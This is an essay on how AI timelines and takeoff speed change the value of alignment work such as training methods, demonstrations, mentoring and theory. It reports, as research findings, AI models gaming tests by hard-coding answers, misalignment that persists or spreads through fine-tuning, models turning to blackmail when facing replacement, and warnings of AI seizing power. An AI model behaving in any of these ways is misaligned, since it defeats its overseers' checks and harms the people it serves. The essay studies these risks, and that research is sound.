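# How AI timelines and takeoff speed change the value of direct and indirect alignment research

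## Direct and indirect alignment research, timelines and takeoff speed

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and keep doing it as they become more capable than the people who check their work. Suppose a researcher has two years to work on alignment, starting in January 2027. She could improve a method for training AI models, build an experiment that lets lawmakers watch a model misbehave, mentor newcomers, or develop theory about what it would take for a very capable machine to have safe goals. She can probably do only one of these well. Her choice depends on her talents, and also on when she expects very capable AI to arrive and how fast she expects it to improve from there. Funders face the same choice on a larger scale when they divide money among these kinds of project.

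Alignment is difficult because developers cannot directly give a model their intentions. They train it on examples, or on a score such as the share of tests its code passes, and the score only approximates what they want. A coding assistant can then learn to tamper with the tests, and a chatbot can learn to agree with whatever the user believes. These failures are annoying but mostly visible. The worry is that later systems will fail in ways that are more harmful and harder to notice. In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI conceded that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human, with goals its makers did not intend) could do grievous harm to the world. It also expected to need new alignment techniques as its models grew more powerful, and tests to show when the old ones were failing.

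### Four projects

Alignment work is direct if someone can use its result to make an AI system safer. It is indirect if it helps by changing what other people know, decide or can do.

Improving a training method is the plainest case of direct work. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied training data that teaches a skill and a bad habit together. One dataset contained solutions to Python exercises that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on these solutions learns to hard-code answers too. Wichers and colleagues kept the solutions but rewrote the exercises to ask openly for code that would pass the given test and fail on everything else. When they gave the trained model new problems without that request, it hard-coded less and solved more than a model trained on the same solutions without the request.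 They got broadly similar results when the training data contained a flattering maths tutor, abusive forum replies or a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

Their explanation is that a model which already misbehaves on request learns nothing new from examples of misbehaving on request, so training does not push the habit into its general behaviour. In the four cases where they could check this, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better afterwards (correlations from 0.57 to 0.90). The explanation fits worst in the main Python experiment, where the small model did not hard-code answers when asked to, but the method worked anyway. They attribute this to the model's poor grasp of instructions. To use the method, developers must know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, and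 in the maths setting, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction removed much of the benefit. The work still counts as direct because a developer could use the method in a training run as it stands.

A demonstration is an experiment meant to show decision-makers that an AI system behaves dangerously. Demonstrations often draw on ordinary research. For example, models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to become malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples reduced the effect on the standard test questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeats this training with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and finds that the misaligned answers return under several other system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation),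 including a benign one.

This is a warning to anyone relying on inoculation. It also provides most of what a demonstration needs, which is a model that passes its safety test and then fails it after a harmless change to its instructions. Somebody would still have to stage the demonstration and show it to a legislator. Staging it would not make any model safer, and any benefit would come from what the legislator did next.

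Mentoring is part of field-building, which means recruiting, training and organising the people who will do the research later. In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on catastrophic risks, recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

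The last option, theory, is a kind of conceptual research, which studies what alignment requires and why methods should work, often with no immediate use. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) gives agent foundations and decision theory as examples. Agent foundations is the attempt to state mathematically what it is for a system to have goals and act on them, and decision theory studies how such a system should choose. Nesov's argument covers research that human effort alone might not make practical for decades. Conceptual research can be direct if it yields a rule that a developer can apply, but more often it changes how other researchers think.

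These labels describe effects better than projects, because one project can have both direct and indirect effects. *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers and colleagues, is direct work, but it also came out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which the AI developer Anthropic runs for newcomers. Seven of the paper's eleven authors were fellows there or scholars of MATS, another training programme, and the other four came from established organisations. Had the method failed completely, the field would still have gained seven people who had taken an alignment experiment from idea to paper. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, the research organisation that also published Ord's essay, makes the general point that direct work aimed at powerful AI arriving early builds a community that can turn to other problems if it arrives late.

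A payoff lag is the time from starting a piece of work to its first effect on the outcome. A single project can have two payoff lags. For example, a project might produce a new training method and also start people's careers, and the lag for the method may be unrelated to the lag for the careers.

### When AI arrives, and how fast it then improves

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI reaches a stated level of capability. People often quote it as a single year, which leaves out most of the information. Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI early. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then and a 10% chance that it will take until after 2050. The stated level matters as much as the spread. Ord's own median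 of 2038 is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he belongs to.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and it is separate from timelines. Thomas Kwa makes this distinction in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He counts the time until AI can automate coding or match the best AI researchers as timelines, and the time from there to superintelligence as takeoff. His model treats programming skill and research judgement as one thing, so he offers it as a forecast of the timeline only.

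Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy uses a different starting point. It measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could do all of them. The two periods may hardly overlap, so a "three-year takeoff" by Davidson's definition does not imply one by Kwa's.

The time available for useful alignment research depends on takeoff speed as well as on when advanced AI arrives. In two hypothetical scenarios, an AI company finds in June 2032 that its newest system can do the work of its best researchers. In the fast scenario, the company sets a vast number of copies to improving its software, and by October it has systems whose reasoning no human expert can follow. In the slow scenario, each improvement needs much more computing power than the last, chip factories take years to build, and systems of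 that strength appear only in 2037. A student who starts a doctorate in 2029 and finishes in 2034 would graduate about two years too late for her training to help in the fast scenario. In the slow one, she would have three years to work alongside AI systems about as good at research as she is.

Timelines and takeoff speed are distinct but related, and there is disagreement about the direction of the relationship. Forethought expects a later arrival to bring a slower takeoff. If each gain in intelligence is hard to get, AI takes longer both to reach human level and to move past it. Software research, the fastest of the feedback loops, is also likely to be the first that AI automates. According to a copy of OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, many at the company instead thought a short timeline more likely to lead to a slow takeoff, because a newly capable system would have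 less spare computing power to exploit.

Both claims can be right. Forethought infers how hard the problem is from how long it takes, whereas OpenAI's point concerns what accumulates during the wait. If the difficulty were fixed, a longer wait would make the takeoff faster. But nobody knows the difficulty, and a long wait is evidence that it is high. Forethought's inference seems more useful to someone planning two years of work, because she is trying to guess which scenario she faces and has little power over when advanced AI arrives.

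### The common view

Most advice to someone in the researcher's position is roughly to do direct work or build a quick demonstration if timelines are short, and to build the field and work on theory if they are long. Forethought's examples fit this pattern. Outreach to high-school and college students is worth much less if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045, while detailed plans for using existing techniques are worth most in the 2027 case.

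The advice to favor work that pays off soon when timelines are short seems almost self-evident, because work that arrives too late has no effect. The division into direct and indirect research is at best a rough guide to how soon a project pays off. For example, the common view recommends demonstrations under short timelines, even though they are indirect. Whether the advice holds in a given case depends on how long the work takes, who else will do it, and how much it matters in each scenario.

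Ord uses his own work as a writer to show how timelines affect long projects. A book takes about five years from planning to influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book begun now keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. That is a much smaller discount than "short timelines are plausible" tends to suggest. It depends on his broad distribution over timelines, and someone who puts the chance at 70% should mostly stop writing books.

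Nesov questions the lag itself, arguing that even a hopelessly incomplete theory could help if later AI systems finish it, because it would give human researchers something definite to direct those systems toward. Charbel-Raphaël, replying under the post, grants that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but thinks short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful because it takes time away from work on existing systems. Neither offers measurements to support these claims.

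The forum post *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* considers a researcher who is sure that catastrophe is likely soon and that no near-term method can reduce the risk. It argues that she should work on long projects, even ones she will probably never finish, because she already believes the quick work is useless. The argument is valid, but it requires a great deal of certainty. If she gives the quick methods even a modest chance of working, either kind of work could be the better choice.

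The value of alignment research can depend as much on who else will do the work as on when advanced AI arrives. Companies that sell coding assistants have commercial reasons to stop their models cheating on tests, so a researcher who improves that kind of training may only speed up work that would have happened without her. Few companies have a commercial reason to fund decision theory. Over a longer timeline, Forethought expects governments and philanthropists to notice the risk of AI takeover and spend more on it, so each early researcher would add less. Ord told Robert Wiblin in an August 2026 interview that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, though he wants a balanced portfolio. In *Broad Timelines* he says the world at large does too little to prepare for an early arrival, while the professionals who already work on AI risk may be doing too much. He admits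 that he cannot see their whole portfolio.

Leverage is the difference a given amount of work makes if a particular timeline turns out to be correct. Forethought treats leverage separately from the scenario's probability. A planner needs both, since a scenario with a one-in-ten chance can still deserve most of her effort if her work would make far more difference there. Leverage also varies from person to person. *How much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* notes that young people can contribute more easily if timelines are long.

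The value of early alignment research also depends on how well researchers can foresee the problem. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord used the term nearsightedness for the risk that early research on a distant problem addresses the wrong part of it or duplicates what others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction was worth ten times as much. In his view, early technical research was useful mainly for attracting academics and funders, or for showing which risks were real. He guessed these magnitudes rather than calculating them, and he was writing when surveyed experts put an even chance of human-level AI at 2040 or later, some 25 to 35 years away. His present median of 2038 leaves a researcher about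 eleven years, so the problem is much closer and field-building has less than half as long to compound.

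## Choosing the date by which research must pay off

The cut-off date is the date after which a piece of research can no longer affect the outcome. Someone who knows that her project will take three years still has to choose this date to judge whether the project will finish in time. People often use the day advanced AI arrives, which is ambiguous because AI could arrive in several senses, possibly years apart. A project that is too late for one of them may be in time for another.

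### Three candidate dates

One candidate is the date when AI research becomes fully automated. The AI Futures Project calls a system that could achieve this a Superhuman AI Researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set the threshold roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. This date matters most for work that adds human researchers to the field. A newcomer whom our researcher mentors is much less useful to a laboratory once it has a better substitute, though he could still advise a government. The date matters less for a training method that companies already use, because automated researchers can keep using it.

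Another candidate is the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* uses a threshold of this kind, though he would accept other markers of similar scale, such as AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chose the threshold because people generally want their plans to pay off before it, and because events are likely to disrupt plans that mature afterwards. Disrupted plans may still have some value, so the threshold is not a strict cut-off.

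The earliest candidate may be the point of no return. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a post from 2020, defined it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thought it might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI, and he gave three examples:

- A company has a superhuman AI that is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger.
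- Many weaker systems are embedded in the economy. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power.
- AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

Kokotajlo treats the point of no return as one date for all projects, but his examples suggest that it differs between them. Once AI profits have hardened political opposition, a demonstration for lawmakers comes too late, but a company could still adopt a better training method. If a developer has a contained superhuman AI and rivals are close behind, a reliable alignment method finished that month might be worth more than anything else in the field, while a new doctoral programme would be worth almost nothing.

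As an invented example, suppose that lawmakers can no longer pass AI legislation after mid-2028, companies fully automate AI research in March 2029, and AI able to take over exists in 2031. A researcher starts in January 2027 and works for two years. If she builds a demonstration for lawmakers, she finishes six months too late, although AI able to take over is still two years away. If she develops a training method, she finishes two months before automation, and companies can use the method for about two years before AI could take over. If she mentors a newcomer who needs a third year to become productive, he is ready ten months after companies stop needing human researchers. All three projects would finish before 2031, so if she considered only the takeover date, she would not see that two of them are too late.

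Kokotajlo also allows that influence might decline over several years instead of disappearing on one day. In that case a late project loses part of its value, and the planner has to estimate how much.

### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Published forecasts rarely concern the same event, and some do not define the event. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, points out that the report gives no definition. Without one, the prediction is hard to grade and can't serve as a deadline for research.

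The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts from a panel of experts and skilled amateurs, using a demanding definition. In Lee's summary, AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave his forecast for the full automation of AI research in a reply to Ord's essay. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, collects forecasts for the "first general AI system".

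| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
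| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, as Lee summarises it | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts are about different events. An AI could take over research at an AI company while still falling short in other professions. The forecasts were also made in different months, and all but those of Lifland and colleagues predate a report that changed many people's minds.

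METR published that report on 5 November 2026, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, on tasks that are easy to measure. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways, and their central dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028.

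There are good reasons not to adopt the 2027 date outright. Much of the evidence comes from one company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts as proprietary, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November essay, argues that AI does far worse on real work than on benchmarks. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His data include little from Anthropic and METR's come only from Anthropic, so both findings could be accurate. The findings differ on whether gains on well-specified tests carry over to messy research, and the redacted material might have helped settle that.

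Sceptical forecasts have also been wrong. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. This is a reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, but 18 months of benchmark progress is a short period for judging a forecast about the middle of the century.

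The most alarming recent warning about the takeover date comes from Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a set of three lectures, he warns that large numbers of AI models acting outside human control might try to bring down a government in 2027, and could succeed. According to Mother Jones, even people who worry about such risks mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months. None of the forecasts in the table covers the point of no return. The closest to such a forecast is in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it unlikely but realistically possible that humanity passes that point in 2027. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below one half.

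### Ord's case for a wide distribution

Ord responds to this disagreement by recommending "broad timelines", a distribution wide enough to include both early and late arrival, for two reasons. First, well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that she has better judgment than equally able people, an assumption that is wrong about half the time. Second, most experts' own distributions are already wide. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra (now at METR) and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks averaging them would be a reasonable choice. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected the same year, every 80%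 interval was at least 50 years wide.

The shape of a timeline distribution matters to planners as much as its width. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reported it in March 2026, rises quickly to a peak and then trails off over decades. Its median is 2030, with 28% of the probability on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is more stretched out.

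The argument from disagreement is strongest when everyone has seen roughly the same evidence. That may no longer be the case, since METR's researchers have seen data that most forecasters have not. Greenblatt had also already told Ord that deferring to other experts did not lengthen his timelines by much. The argument that individual experts are uncertain has held up better. Even the November forecast of 35–65% before 2028 leaves a large chance that the event comes later. Kokotajlo's repeated revisions also suggest uncertainty. He lengthened his timeline in 2025 after publishing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI destroys humanity, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. He shortened it in April 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were slightly shorter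 and that they were somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they shortened their timelines again, by much more.

Ord concludes that people who work on AI risk probably underrate projects that need five or more years to pay off, such as founding a field or an organisation, completing a doctorate, doing foundational research or changing careers. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be her best option about half the time after she allows for AI timelines. He argues that a person's best option is often several times better than her second best, so it can lose much of its value and still be the best. The median date in his AI timeline was twelve years away when he wrote, so even a ten-year project keeps more than half its value.

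Ord's main example of a long project, Giving What We Can, is weaker support. He and the philosopher William MacAskill launched it in 2009, and its members pledge part of their income to charity. It had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. That growth is striking, but Ord chose a project that had succeeded, and it has had longer to grow than his median AI timeline would give a project started now.

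If transformative AI comes as late as 2035, the leading companies, the technology and the government may all be different by then. Ord therefore advises people planning for that case to put less effort into work that depends on present conditions. For example, a method designed for one company's current training process could be finished well before 2035 and still be useless by then.

### The book, worked through

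To find how much of a project's value survives, multiply the value it would have with no deadline by the chance that the cut-off has not come when the project pays off. For a lag of *L* years,

expected value = value with no deadline × (1 − chance that the cut-off comes within *L* years).

Ord's book has a five-year lag and keeps 80% of its value under his forecast. Under Greenblatt's forecast, there is a 50% chance that the cut-off comes within five years, so the book keeps half its value.

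To beat a project that pays off almost at once, the book would have to be worth 1.25 times as much on Ord's numbers and twice as much on Greenblatt's. A fairer comparison is with a project that takes two and a half years, which keeps 75% of its value on Greenblatt's forecast. The book would have to be worth 1.5 times as much as that project.

The 80% and the 50% are not quite comparable, because Ord's figure is for AI able to transform the world and Greenblatt's is for the automation of AI research. This could explain some of the difference. Automation is a doubtful cut-off for a book, which works by changing what readers do, because readers can still vote, regulate or resign after a company has automated its research. The relevant date is when readers' decisions stop mattering, which could be earlier or later than either milestone.

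The formula also treats the book as delivering all its value on one day. Ord's earlier book, *The Precipice*, has had influence for years, and he still meets people who went into work on catastrophic risks after reading it. If a book's effect is instead spread evenly between the fifth and tenth years, it keeps about 72% of its value on Ord's forecast and about 36% on Greenblatt's. The calculation extends both forecasts to the tenth year using a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the cut-off arrives given that it has not arrived yet.

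Neither man had seen METR's report when he gave these numbers. If we give equal weight to Ord, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project, and assume that the project's November forecast leaves the book no value, the simple formula gives an average of about 43%. That rules out a book that is only slightly better than the alternatives, but not one that is three times better.

### Planning around a single year

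Planning as if a forecast's median were certain is the easiest way to avoid these calculations, but it can rank projects in exactly the wrong order. The table below applies Kokotajlo's March 2026 distribution to three invented projects that all begin that month. Each project's value is what it would be worth if its results arrived in time.

| Time to pay off | Value if in time | Value if the cut-off is certain to be 2030 | Expected value on the full distribution |
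|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 years | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 7 years | 3 | 0 | 1.11 |

The planner who counts on 2030 picks the four-year project, which seems to finish just in time, and rejects the seven-year one. On the full distribution, the seven-year project is the best of the three and the four-year project is the worst. The four-year project has only an even chance of arriving in time, while the seven-year project has a 37% chance but is worth much more if finished in time. If it were worth less than about 2.4 times as much as the one-year project, the one-year project would be best.

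The opposite mistake is to use uncertainty as an excuse to pick the most convenient date. Ord expects government ministers to do this, and compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. A researcher who enjoys theory can likewise find a respectable expert who expects AI in 2045, and one who wants a job at an AI company can find an expert who expects it next year. One safeguard is to write down the cut-off date and the probabilities before comparing projects.

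Ord also thinks we can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because he expects it to last until events are upon us. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast, it said it expected some narrowing on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow, especially if AI turned out to be further away.

Mowshowitz would reject any plan that would be too late if the crucial events happen in 2027, and any plan that has no fallback if they do not. Taken literally, the demand to be ready in 2027 would exclude Ord's book and most doctorates. That seems too strict for one person's project, which needs only a good enough chance of paying off in time. The demand makes more sense for a government or a company, which can prepare for 2027 and later years at once.

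Our researcher's two-year project would pay off in January 2029. It would keep about 90% of its value on Ord's forecast and a little under 75% on Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's spring forecasts. If her cut-off is AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, it would keep less than 65% on the AI Futures Project's November forecast, which gives at least a 35% chance that such AI will exist a year before she finishes.

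## How long it takes to train researchers and build a field

The newcomer in the invented example needed three years to become productive, which was too long. If he actually needs one year, mentoring him is among the researcher's quicker projects, but if he needs eight, she should probably not mentor him under most AI timeline forecasts. The time he needs depends on the work he is meant to do. He can co-write a paper long before he can run his own project, and he probably needs to run a few projects before he can train anyone else.

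### From application to first paper

MATS, the programme that trained some of the inoculation prompting researchers, pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) set an application deadline of 7 June and planned ten weeks of research, from 28 September to 4 December. A successful applicant would therefore finish six months after the deadline, and more than half of that time would be spent waiting for the programme to start. MATS also lets fellows apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Most seem to want one, since 50 of the 63 participants in the winter of 2023–24 applied for the shorter extension that MATS offered then.

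New researchers often seem to publish their first paper within about a year of starting. In a survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025, 12 of 33 respondents in the newest cohort had published something (MATS, 2026). In the previous cohort, which started about half a year earlier, 22 of 30 had, and nine of them had a paper at a top conference. The groups are small, and successful alumni are more likely to answer.

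Many MATS participants were nearly ready when they arrived. More than a quarter of the 2023–24 cohort had a doctorate or were working on one, and MATS accepted only 15% of applicants. By summer 2026 it had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship, typically accepts around 3%. Someone without a research background would presumably take longer, but the MATS figures don't show how much longer.

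A doctorate takes three or four years in Britain and usually five or more in the United States. If all its value came at graduation, an American doctorate would have about the same lag as Ord's book and lose about the same share of its value. This overstates the loss for the research itself, because doctoral students in machine learning often publish in their first two years. Under short timelines, a student should ask whether those early papers would be worth writing even if she never graduated.

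### From first paper to independence

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and scope them without constant guidance, is perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. They also said a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can work independently or does good work only under close supervision.

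The fastest people become mentors within two or three years. MATS began in 2021, and by 2023 its alumni had co-founded two research organisations, Apollo Research and Timaeus. Jesse Hoogland, a co-founder of Timaeus, was mentoring MATS participants in January 2024. These cases are exceptional, and the academic route of a doctorate and then a search for a permanent post usually takes much longer. So three years, the figure used for the hypothetical newcomer, is too long for a first paper and perhaps too short for an ordinary researcher to become a mentor.

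New organisations also take a few years to have much influence, and most stay small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists technical organisations with their founding years and estimated staff numbers. The ten founded in 2023 had a median of seven staff two years later. Three of them (the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research) employed 100 of the group's 136 staff. METR published its report on Anthropic about three years after its founding. The list includes very few closures, so it probably omits some organisations that failed early.

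### How fast the field has grown

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* also estimates the size of the whole field in full-time equivalents. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how rarely AI safety research addresses racial harm, counts papers at major research venues instead. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
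| Technical staff at AI safety organisations | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | 26% |
| Governance, policy and advocacy staff | 100 (2022) | 500 (2025) | 71% |
| Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" | 45 (2022) | over 300 (2025) | 88% or more |
| AI safety papers accepted at the venues studied | 34 (2020) | 1,282 (2025) | 107% |

The staff figures are rough. A curve fitted to the technical organisations' whole history gives growth of 21% a year, or doubling about every three and a half years. Some of the growth since 2022 may come from better counting. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. It also leaves out the many academics who do this research without belonging to an AI safety organisation, as one commenter who works on technical safety at a university pointed out.

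Those academics may also explain why the number of safety papers has grown so much faster than the number of staff. The number of papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. No training programme could have produced 420 extra papers in a year. MATS credits its fellows with a little over 150 in four years. Most of the increase probably came from researchers who already knew how to write a machine-learning paper and either changed their subject or began to describe their existing work as safety. This matters to field-builders because persuading a trained researcher to switch is much quicker than training a new one.

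### Older fields

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser looked for lessons in the histories of other young fields, mainly to guide grants on AI risk.

Bioethics, the case Muehlhauser studied most closely, began in the 1960s. Heart transplants and research scandals raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on, so philosophers and theologians took them up. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did. So an institute could reach a useful size in about three years, but the field needed ten to twenty years to change how doctors train. Muehlhauser thinks $10–20 million of early funding probably played a major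 part, and that the funders also got lucky.

Neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, took longer. Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938 to discuss reviving economic liberalism, but their ideas became dominant in the United States and Britain only around 1980. The economist Friedrich Hayek had persuaded the movement's funders to cultivate academics and journalists for decades instead of seeking political victories. Muehlhauser suspects that the support of big business mattered more than this strategy, and few people stand to profit from alignment research the way big business stood to profit from neoliberalism.

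AI governance seems to have developed faster than either. The Centre for the Governance of AI opened in 2018, about two years after Ord first heard the term "AI governance" from Dafoe. By 2025 it had about 40 staff, and both the British government and the European Union had set up AI offices that needed people with this training.

In all three cases, outside events created much of the demand. American courts and government commissions turned to bioethicists in the 1970s and 1980s, inflation and stagnation discredited the neoliberals' rivals in the 1970s, and ChatGPT was released in late 2022, just before governance work picked up. People who had prepared were ready to meet that demand. On this view, how long field-building takes to produce results depends partly on when demand for the field arrives. If demand for some neglected part of alignment arrives in 2028, the people who benefit will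 be those who began by about 2025 or who can retrain within months.

These cases are weak evidence about how often field-building works. Muehlhauser chose them partly because they resembled AI risk research in 2016 and partly because good histories of them existed, and historians seldom write about small fields that disappeared. He did include two fields that grew very slowly: cryonics, which preserves people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, which aims to build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both courted the public before they had done much technical work, and antagonised scientists in neighbouring fields. This may have slowed their growth, but both fields may also have stalled simply because their central claims were doubtful. He thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its funders, but he is unsure.

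### What mentoring costs

Field-building takes mentors away from their own research. In the winter of 2023–24, the average MATS participant had three hours of contact with a mentor each week. Over ten weeks and 63 participants, that is about 1,900 hours, roughly one researcher's working year, or less if mentors met several people at once. Mentors' time is unusually valuable, and when MATS asked them about taking one more person, 95% said it would slow their own projects.

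MATS employs research managers who check on participants' progress and handle some of the planning. It asked the same mentors how many hours this saved them and what size of grant they would accept instead of the help. Those who had saved time valued it at an average of $690 an hour. At that price, the average participant used about $21,000 of a mentor's time, compared with a stipend of about $12,000. The hourly figure is very rough, because only about 15 mentors answered and the question was hypothetical. Many mentors also said that the programme had advanced their own projects.

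A shortage of mentors limits growth more than a shortage of applicants. Between that winter and summer 2026, applications to MATS rose about fivefold and the number of places roughly doubled, while the number of mentors went from about 20 to about 100. Some of the new mentors presumably share fellows, but doubling the places still took many more mentors. In the 2025 interviews, employers said that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality falls, even when there is money to hire more. They therefore look for people who need little supervision, which makes it harder for juniors to get the experience they need to become senior. Research managers can help, since they need less research experience than mentors, but the median mentor thought they had increased his or her output by only about 10%.

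Rapid training can also push too many people into one research area. In 2023–24, 52% of the final presentations at MATS were about interpretability, which tries to understand models by examining their internal workings. MATS worried that its programme of about 60 people could unintentionally steer the whole field, which it estimated at about 500 technical researchers, and planned to reduce interpretability's share. If Ord is right that early research is nearsighted, training a large group in today's favourite method is risky, especially if advanced AI arrives late.

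### If AI arrives soon

Forethought argues that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the field will be shorter of talent than of money, because it will have little time to train and onboard anyone. Longer timelines would give new researchers time to become mentors themselves. If the technical field grows 21% a year, it would not double between now and the hypothetical automation date of March 2029.

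The objection is strong against outreach to students and new doctoral programmes. It is weaker against short fellowships, which can produce useful research even if the fellows' later careers contribute nothing. In one project from Anthropic's fellowship, fellows used a model that preferred owls to generate sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers, and the second model came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, though only when both models were built on the same base model. A developer that trains one model on another's output can act on this finding immediately. Another project found that models from several companies would resort to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement.

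Under short timelines, a fellowship is mostly a way to add people to direct work. The mentor should pick a project she wants finished and take on someone who can help finish it. This works less well if the project needs her full attention.

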